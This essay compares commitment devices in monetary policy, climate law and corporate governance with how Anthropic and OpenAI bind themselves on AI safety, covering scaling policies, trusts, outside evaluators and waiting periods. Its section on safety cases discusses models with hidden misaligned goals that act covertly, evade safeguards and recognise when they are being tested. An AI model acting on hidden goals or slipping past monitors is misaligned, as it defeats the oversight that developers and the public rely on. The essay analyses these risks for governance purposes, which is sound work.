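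A company can also cite safety as the reason for a delay that suits it for other reasons. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a training run could free chips for existing customers, so the pause may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. The safety concern could still be real, and OpenAI's extra monitoring itself uses computing power.

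Nine decisions by two companies are too few to establish a pattern. They also leave out Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Jackson thinks have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns while they try to catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks even Anthropic only sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing.

Many similar decisions probably remain private. Anthropic's summer pause had lasted weeks before the public heard about it. Neither company has published a list of models it delayed in earlier years or said how often it refused requests for more time before a launch.

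## What has lengthened planning horizons in other fields

AI companies slowed down in 2026 one decision at a time, and nothing obliges them to do so again. In other fields, legislators and shareholders have tried to bind institutions to longer planning horizons by protecting central bankers from politicians, writing distant climate targets into law, delaying executives' pay, cutting back financial reporting and putting companies under the control of foundations. The results vary widely, and only some of these arrangements protect people outside the organisation.

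### Central banks and the temptation to break a promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained that a government's promise of low inflation is hard to believe because the government can gain by breaking the promise once people believe it.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation, and workers and employers agree next year's wages on that basis. If the government then cuts interest rates and prices rise by 3%, companies earn more for what they sell while wages stay the same. The companies hire more people, and unemployment falls, perhaps just before an election. The table shows the government's score for each outcome. The government gains six points for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and loses points equal to the square of the inflation rate for the damage inflation does.

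| | People expect no inflation | People expect 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers no inflation | 0 | −18 |
| Government delivers 3% | 9 | −9 |

The government does better with 3% inflation whatever people expect. Workers and employers can see this, so they agree on wages that allow for 3%. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs, and the government scores −9 when it could have scored 0 by committing itself in advance.

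The temptation doesn't depend on impatience. A government that cared equally about every year until 2100 would face the same table each year, although it would have more reason to protect its reputation. Kydland and Prescott also gave the example of a government that announces it will not build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain. People build there anyway, because they expect the government to give in once the houses are built. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Conducted by Rule or by Discretion*, a textbook chapter, compares the government's policy to refusing to negotiate with hostage-takers, and concludes that policymakers can sometimes do better without discretion.

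Legislators lengthen planning horizons in monetary policy by giving a central bank a goal, letting it set interest rates and making its leaders hard to dismiss. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms and whom the president can remove only "for cause". If every governor served a full term, one seat would open every two years, and a president would fill only two of the seven in four years. Many governors leave early, so presidents usually fill more.

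*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent banks, so some economists argued that independence reduced inflation without a trade-off.

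The comparison cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both protect its central bank's independence and punish any government that lets prices rise. The economist Adam Posen argued that banks and other financial companies lobby for independence and low inflation because inflation hurts them.

Better evidence comes from Britain, where a new government surprised investors in May 1997 by giving the Bank of England control of interest rates. Within weeks, the long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point. The British public can hardly have turned so strongly against inflation in that time, so the bank's new powers probably caused most of the fall.

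A central bank's legal independence has little effect if politicians ignore it. The economist Carola Binder studied reports on more than 100 central banks and found that about a tenth of them faced political pressure at any one time, and that inflation was higher in countries where this happened. In Turkey, President Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. After he removed the third in March 2021, the lira fell as much as 15% on the next trading day. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

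Independent central banks have also failed without political interference. According to a Cato Institute article on central bank independence, the worst financial crisis since the 1930s came in 2007–09, after governments had given central bankers wide discretion over economic policy. Inflation had been low for years beforehand, so the banks were meeting their main target while dangerous debts built up. Independence also did not prevent American inflation from reaching 9.1% in June 2022.

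### The Federal Reserve in court

In August 2025 President Trump said he was removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that Trump had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. The ruling protects Cook for now, but a president who followed the proper procedure might still be able to remove her.

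The same day, the court took similar protection away from other agencies. It voted six to three to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 91-year-old precedent that had required cause for such dismissals (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). Fortune (2026) reported that presidents can now fire the heads of independent agencies at will, with the Federal Reserve as the one important exception.

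Congress could still give 14-year terms to the leaders of an agency meant to take a long view of some other danger. But a president could dismiss them on the first day unless the court treated the agency like the Federal Reserve.

### A climate target set twelve years ahead

Each government has a reason to leave costly cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to the next. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is meant to stop this by dividing a distant goal into nearer ones. The goal was to cut emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament changed it to net zero, meaning the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

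The act works through carbon budgets, each of which limits the country's total emissions over five years. The government must set each budget about 12 years before it begins. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level, and ministers who choose a different one must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament each year on whether the country is on course, and the government must reply by 15 October. The latest report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), went to Parliament on 24 June.

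Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026) says that emissions fell by a further 1.8% in 2025 and that Britain is on track to meet the fourth and fifth budgets, which run to 2032. Emissions from transport and buildings are now the hardest to cut. Britain is less likely to meet its Paris Agreement pledge to cut emissions by 68% by 2030. *Government must implement faster transition to electrification* (2026), from the energy company Drax, describes a "significant gap" between that pledge and the projected cuts.

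Not all of this is due to the act, and nobody can observe what Britain would have done without it. The recession after 2008 reduced emissions, as did European carbon prices and the replacement of coal by gas and wind. Carbon budgets also leave out the emissions from making imported goods, so the figures improve when a British factory closes and its customers buy from abroad.

The act's effect on government planning is easier to see. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's climate strategy did not explain in enough detail how it would meet future budgets, and in 2024 it found the replacement unlawful too. Both times ministers had to write a new plan. The court could stop them from setting a target without a credible plan to reach it, though it could not order them to cut emissions.

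Setting a target is still much easier than meeting it. David Cameron's government set the fourth budget in 2011, and by the time it began in 2023, Rishi Sunak was the fourth prime minister to follow Cameron. The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042, and at least two general elections will take place before it starts. A minister can therefore take credit for an ambitious budget and leave a successor to meet it. The committee's yearly reports help a little, because they also show whether the current government is adopting the policies that later budgets need.

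Scotland missed most of its legally binding annual emissions targets, and in 2024 it gave up its goal of a 75% cut by 2030, which it was about to miss. A new act replaced the annual targets with five-year emissions budgets starting in 2026, according to the Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework*. There was a good argument for the change, since one cold winter can push a single year's emissions over the limit, but it also showed that a parliament can rewrite a target it finds too hard.

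The whole British act now faces a similar threat. The House of Commons passed it in 2008 by 463 votes to three. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative Party, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, which would take only an ordinary majority in Parliament. The Institution of Civil Engineers (2026) writes that "the consensus on climate action is fracturing". The Climate Change Committee has tried to answer worries about the expense, stating in a headline on its *Carbon budgets* page that net zero by 2050 would cost less than a single fossil-fuel price shock.

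Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, so most of the benefit from its cuts goes to people in other countries and to people not yet born. As well as lengthening a government's planning horizon, the act therefore commits one country to pay for reducing harm that falls mostly on others.

### Pay that arrives years later

Chief executives tend to slow investment shortly before they can sell their shares. Boards can make them wait longer to sell, or withhold part of an award until the executives meet goals several years away.

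It is difficult to tell whether this helps, because success makes it easier for a company to be patient. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, got around this problem by studying shareholder votes on 808 proposals for long-term executive pay from 1997 to 2012. Most failed by a wide margin, but a few votes were very close. At the telecommunications company Lucent, for example, a proposal passed in 2005 with 50.1% of the vote. Companies where a proposal narrowly passes should be much like those where one narrowly fails, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the result of the vote.

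The table shows how much better a company's shares did on the day of the meeting if it passed a proposal, after adjusting for wider market movements.

| Proposals compared | Number | Difference in share return |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the threshold | 152 | 0.7% |
| Within 5 points | 65 | 1.4% |
| Within 2.5 points | 19 | 2.3% |
| All, using fitted curves | 808 | 1.1% |

The closest votes give the fairest comparison, but 19 are too few for a precise estimate. For the last row, Flammer and Bansal fitted one curve to the failed proposals and another to the successful ones, then measured the gap between the curves at the threshold. A gain of 1.1% is about $160 million for a company of the sample's median size, $14.2 billion.

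Profits took longer to respond. Between two and four years after the vote, the return on assets at companies that had narrowly passed a proposal was 0.9 percentage points higher; the average return was about 11%. Their research spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, or roughly a ninth of average research spending. They moved into more unfamiliar fields and produced more patents that other inventors cited very often and more that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect if their managers had become more willing to take risks.

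The votes were advisory, so boards could ignore them, although long-term pay did increase after proposals passed. Most of the companies were also large and had activist shareholders. Shareholders are much less likely to succeed in imposing such a policy where the founders hold most of the votes. Using shareholder proposals may soon become harder at other companies too, because the SEC moved in September 2026 to scrap its rules on them (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*).

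Delayed pay benefits people outside the company less. After the votes, companies scored higher for their treatment of employees and the environment, but their scores for customers and wider society barely changed. The ratings counted only good practices, so a company could score higher without reducing the harm it did.

Boards can instead make executives' pay depend on social or environmental results. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that the share of S&P 500 companies doing this rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013, and that it was more common in high-emission industries such as mining and oil. Companies that adopted it became more valuable and cut their emissions. This is weaker evidence than the close votes, because companies that choose such goals may already have been planning to change. A board can also choose goals that its executives will easily meet.

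### Fewer financial reports

Each financial report gives investors another chance to lose faith in a project that has not yet paid off. Paul Polman ended quarterly reporting at Unilever in 2009, when he ran the company. He said managers then stopped discussing whether to delay a product or an investment to meet quarterly commitments.

The strongest American evidence comes from a period when companies had to start reporting more often. The SEC required annual reports in 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Some stock exchanges required quarterly reports earlier, so companies switched at different times. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compared companies that had to report more often with similar ones whose schedule stayed the same.

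Investment in buildings and equipment fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets after the change, and stayed lower for at least five years. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $15 million to $19 million less a year. Most of the fall was in industries where investments take longer to pay off. Productivity and sales growth also fell, which suggests that the companies had cut useful investment instead of waste. Kraft and colleagues could not study research spending because the data were too poor.

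British experience suggests otherwise. Companies there had to publish quarterly updates from 2007 until the government dropped the rule in 2014. The CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025), an opinion article, notes that companies did not increase their investment or research spending afterwards. Earlier research had found that investment did not fall when the rule began, either.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kraft and colleagues note that 94% of the British companies that had to start publishing updates described their business in words and gave no quarterly sales or profit figures, so investors had few new numbers to react to. Most companies also kept publishing updates after 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017), the study behind the CFA Institute's claim, found that fewer than a tenth had stopped by the end of 2015. Britain's rule changes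 therefore did not really test what happens when companies report half as often.

The American result is old, however. Investors in the 1960s had few ways to follow a company other than its reports, while some now buy satellite images of retailers. Publishing fewer reports might therefore reduce scrutiny of a company less today than it would have then.

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes letting almost 6,000 companies choose to report every six months instead of every quarter. The SEC doubts the change would do much for investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and thinks executives' pay and the forecasts companies give investors may matter more. It also warns that investors would take longer to find out about bad management.

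Letting companies choose how often to report may weaken the effect further. Kraft and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which managers want to disclose less so they can invest for the long term, but cannot credibly commit to doing so. A company that reports less often than its rivals may seem to be hiding something, and lenders and underwriters often ask for quarterly figures anyway.

By 8 August, the SEC had received more than 170,000 letters about its proposal to cut company filings, and 99.5% of them opposed it, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. It was still a proposal in late November, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

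### Owners who never sell

A company is safer from impatient investors if its controlling owner never intends to sell. In Denmark, foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. A founder typically gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow a written charter. The foundation uses its votes to choose the company's board and gives much of its income to research or charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the company's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes.

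Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared Danish companies with different kinds of owner in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundation-owned companies changed owners far less often, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that covered finance, investment and employment. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed companies owned by foundations performed about as well as others, although many economists would have expected them to be badly run because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well.

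These companies probably survive longer partly because founders tend to give away businesses that are already successful and would be likely to last under any owner. A company with little debt and an owner that refuses to sell can also outlive better-run rivals, so survival does not prove that a company made good long-term decisions.

The evidence on family-controlled companies is less encouraging, and suggests that long horizons do not necessarily come with bold long-term investment. *Investment Policy in Family Controlled Firms* (Anderson, Duru and Reeb, 2012) examined about 2,000 of the largest American companies. Family-controlled companies spent less on long-term investment than companies with many small shareholders, and preferred buildings and equipment to research. A family with most of its wealth in one company has good reason to avoid research that may fail, even if it hopes to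 pass the company on to its grandchildren.

Even a foundation that cannot be outvoted or bought out can become impatient when its company faces competition. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors of Novo Nordisk announced that they would leave because the foundation that controls the company wanted faster change than they did. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs.

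A charitable owner may even decide to sell. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate company Hershey invited bids because it wanted to spread its investments. People in the company's home town protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a court order. The trust then turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion, largely because of this outside intervention.

Stable control gives outsiders little protection by itself. The Porsche and Piëch families have more than half the votes at Volkswagen, and the German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth. The company still fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, a fraud exposed in 2015. Its controlling owners had strong reasons to think about the company's distant future, but the pollution mostly affected other people.

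### What makes a long-term commitment last

The table compares what each arrangement asks for, who can enforce it and whom it protects.

| Arrangement | Measurable target | Who can enforce it | Cost of abandoning it | Longer horizon? | Protects outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent central bank | Inflation | The bank, by setting interest rates | Dearer borrowing, often at once | Yes, by a few years | Not its purpose |
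| Climate Change Act | Emissions within Britain | Courts, though only over plans | Criticism and lawsuits | Yes, for planning | Yes |
| Long-term executive pay | Share price or profit | The board | Executives lose pay | Yes, until the pay arrives | Only if pay depends on the harm |
| Half-yearly reports | None | Nobody | None | Uncertain | No |
| Foundation ownership | Usually none | The foundation, by choosing directors | Possible legal action | Probably | Only if the charter demands it |

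A measurable target lets outsiders see when an organisation has broken its promise. Inflation is especially suitable because statisticians publish it every month, whereas critics have nothing definite to check when a foundation's charter requires it to protect a company's future. But the organisation may meet the target and neglect whatever it leaves out, as central banks neglected debt before 2007. AI companies do not yet have a comparable target, since OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how to measure a model's capability.

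Someone also needs the power to act when the target is in danger. A central bank can raise interest rates the same day without anyone else's approval. The Climate Change Committee can only advise, so the Climate Change Act would be much weaker if campaigners could not take the government to court. Israel's and Hungary's short-lived commissioners for future generations also depended on the goodwill of politicians.

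Power alone will not protect an arrangement if its opponents can abolish it without much political damage, and the timing of that damage matters as much as its size. A politician who attacks a central bank may see the currency fall the next morning, well before the next election. Someone who repeals a climate law can promise lower bills at once, while most of the harm will come decades later and much of it abroad. The law is therefore vulnerable to the same gap in timing it was meant to correct, and depends more on public support than a central bank does. Even immediate harm does not always deter politicians. Turkey's government kept interfering with its central bank as the lira fell.

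Delayed pay or a patient owner may be enough to correct an organisation that neglects a danger only because the harm is distant. If the harm falls on other people, the arrangement must cover that harm explicitly and hold someone accountable for it, as carbon budgets and pay linked to emissions do. That is possible for carbon dioxide because companies can measure the tonnes they emit each year. A small chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to measure, so a board that wanted to link pay to it would have to use a substitute measure, such as safety test results.

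## Attempts to make AI companies plan further ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to bind themselves with commitments that resemble a central bank's mandate or a foundation's charter. Both have written safety rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, and both let a body that is supposed to look beyond profit choose directors. In 2026 Anthropic also brought outside evaluators into its offices and set a minimum wait before using new models for some research. As in other fields, how well these commitments hold depends largely on whether outsiders can tell when the company must act, whether anyone independent can force it to, and what it loses by backing out.

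### Turning a forecast into a rule

A conditional commitment takes effect only when a danger sign appears. For example, a company can commit to adding certain safeguards once tests show that its AI can help make biological weapons, and to stopping work if the safeguards aren't ready. Managers can accept this rule whether they expect that ability in 2027 or 2037.

The threat of having to pause gives the company a reason to prepare early. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, the danger sign will appear in 24 months, and each month of pause would cost $1 billion. A company that starts building within six months avoids the pause. If it waits 15 months, the safeguard will be nine months late and the pause will cost $9 billion. The company pays all of that, whereas most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on others, so the rule counters externalities as well as short horizons.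 But if the company can easily rewrite the rule in month 24, it has little reason to start early. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example, which promised not to build flood defences, had the same problem.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It described the safeguards for near-term models in detail but left those for models several generations away mostly undefined, though it could hardly have defined them in 2023.

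Over the next two years Anthropic replaced several fixed rules with judgement, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. From October 2024, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. Full evaluations became due every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. That commitment had forced the company to plan at least one step ahead. Anthropic dropped it because dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups.

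A 2024 review by Anthropic had also found that the company missed several requirements. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, but the company was judging its own compliance.

The promise did speed up some safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that, to comply, it developed better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the new level of protection for relevant models in May 2025, 20 months after the first version of the policy. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users getting around the filters than from a stolen model.

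On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause.

| | 2023 to 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a model reaches a threshold | Required safeguards must be in place | Anthropic follows its own plan and recommends stronger measures for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
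| Plans for later safeguards | Fixed levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | Public goals with dates, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments |
| Outside review | Some expert input from 2024 | Full review if a report covers highly capable models and has heavy redactions |

Ambiguous test results were one reason for the change. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too simple to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

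Anthropic also pointed to slow federal action and to safeguards that no single company could build. It cited a RAND report which found that stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave "heightened competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

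These reasons match the explanations based on uncertainty, slow institutions and competition. Impatience is not among them, though a company would be unlikely to give it as a reason.

Semafor reported that one board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with being tied "to the mast", as Odysseus was because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Anthropic loosened its commitments before it reached the higher levels. The company presents this as a point in its favour, since it changed the policy openly instead of defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. But a binding commitment is most useful just before it becomes hard to keep. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. It has revised that threshold since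 February, so nobody can say exactly when the old promise would have required a pause.

Backing out damaged Anthropic's reputation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. This did not prevent the company from selling shares at a very high price nine months later. The policy also remains easy to change, and Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

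The old promise is not known to have stopped any model in the two and a half years it was in force. Anthropic did pause some training in the summer of 2026, though no rule required it. A written promise may therefore affect what a company prepares beforehand more than whether it stops.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. It calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least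 as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. American companies are so close together that Anthropic will seldom be sure of a long lead, and its promise to match careful rivals no longer applies if even one rival is careless. As in the two-company game, each company has to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

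OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders can see a release, so this trigger is easier to check than either of Anthropic's, but it permits weaker safeguards instead of requiring stronger ones. A third company that ignored safety could therefore weaken both OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments.

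Outsiders have little power to enforce any of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic responds to such laws through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's consent.

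### A deadline for safety research

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. The roadmap is meant to set deadlines for safety research, which usually has none. Anthropic wrote that the roadmap should help with work that is hard to prioritise because it can conflict with immediate commercial aims.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised that by 1 January 2027 it would develop its own method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses, could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

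This is a more definite target than most of those in the earlier policy. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it set the goal less than eleven months ahead. Companies can also choose easy goals. Another early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic reported by 2 April that it had launched them. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

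### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

When a company can rewrite its own rules, whether they hold depends on who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

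In principle, this makes the board consider how the company affects outsiders. But the law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could sue only over the harm itself. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that these reports describe effort instead of results. He wants a separate statement of the harm Anthropic's products do to everyone else, because the filing mostly covers harms that might cost the company money.

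The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares, are paid only for their time, and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic named four trustees when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The trust acts through one of the five share classes Anthropic described in its October filing.

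| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
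| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Public investors cannot elect any director the founders oppose. A fund that wanted Anthropic to cut safety work and raise this year's profit would have to persuade the founders or the trustees, or sell its shares.

The trust can be overruled or even ended. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the new share classes existed, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust, but only if the employees agree. Unlike the trustees, who are financially disinterested, the founders and many employees own other shares that have financial value. Some of them may also be among the people most worried about AI.

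Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four trustees' published backgrounds, in global health, national security, law, policy and economics, fit that description. However, the filing also lists AI safety among the expertise the trust is meant to have.

No stated danger sign requires the trustees to act, but since April 2026 they have been able to ask for an outside review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Under the February policy, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the argument that rivals would create the same danger anyway plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise the chief executive and one other official decide. The joint approval requirement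 is the closest thing in Anthropic's rules to an independent veto, although the company's executives judge how large a part the argument played.

### OpenAI's foundation

Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. The foundation received about 26% of the company in an October 2025 restructuring, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it gains when the company's value rises. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the structure took effect, which made it harder to see the foundation as an independent check.

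The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the restructuring with conditions. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt a release. State officials can also hold the foundation to its charitable purpose, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such outside enforcer.

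State officials could also agree to relax these terms. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement should the structure lower the price investors would pay for its shares. According to a paper discussed in the same article, Anthropic's model is preferable, but Anthropic has not resolved the tension between mission and investors either.

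Neither structure has governed a publicly traded company for long. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports a price of $83 each for 980 million shares, about $81 billion in total. OpenAI remains private and said in September that it would not sell shares to the public before 2027.

### Evaluators inside the building

Outsiders can enforce a company's promises only if they know what it is doing. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company kept its commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

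Anthropic began by working with METR, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

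In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears directly on the threshold that the company told investors it might soon meet. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on a question about which METR itself was unsure. The same competitive concern will apply to most of what evaluators learn about the speed of a company's research.

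Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. The comparison with banks is also weak in the respects that matter most, because bank supervisors work for the government, a bank cannot send them away, and their agency can order it to change what it does.

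METR can still embarrass Anthropic if the company breaks a promise. The evaluator has the right to disclose that Anthropic has removed material and whether METR's findings depend on that material. Expelling the evaluators would also attract attention, especially since AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators or auditors.

### Safety cases

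A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and oil rigs. The developer has to show that the system is safe, whereas a model can pass ordinary testing just because nobody found a problem. OpenAI wrote in November that it now requires safety cases, as well as reviews before its staff start using a research model and again before the model is released.

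Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its chapter on misaligned AI rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment throughout its behavior, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being rare.

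A chain of claims like this can look stronger than it is if the claims tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, a 20% chance that it can act on them unnoticed, and a 30% chance that the remaining safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.3%. But a model clever enough to hide its goals from testers may also be good at evading the safeguards. If hidden goals always came with the other two failures, the chance would be 5%, almost 17 times as high. Anthropic lists a related weakness, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

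Safety cases suit a technology that changes quickly, because a company can write a new argument for each new danger, but they give outsiders less to check than a fixed list of controls would. Anthropic acknowledges in its February policy that companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment, so it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. At present, its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy usually decide together.

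### Fourteen days

A fixed waiting period is much easier to check. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Such a rule protects testers from deadline pressure because everyone can include the wait in the schedule from the beginning. Otherwise, a manager has to argue for two more weeks each time, and they always seem to delay something important. If OpenAI had required a minimum two-week wait before public releases in May 2024, the testers of GPT-4o could not have faced a one-week deadline. Anthropic's wait, however, covers only one kind of internal use and does not apply to releases.

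Fourteen days may also be too short. If testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a particular dangerous ability, they have only a 19% chance of finding it within 14 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for the whole industry would raise that chance to between 59% and 74%. Automated testing that did ten weeks' work in one would raise the 14-day chance to 88%.

METR's staff could easily verify the dates, but Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, so it could stop waiting without formally breaking a promise.

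### No expensive test so far

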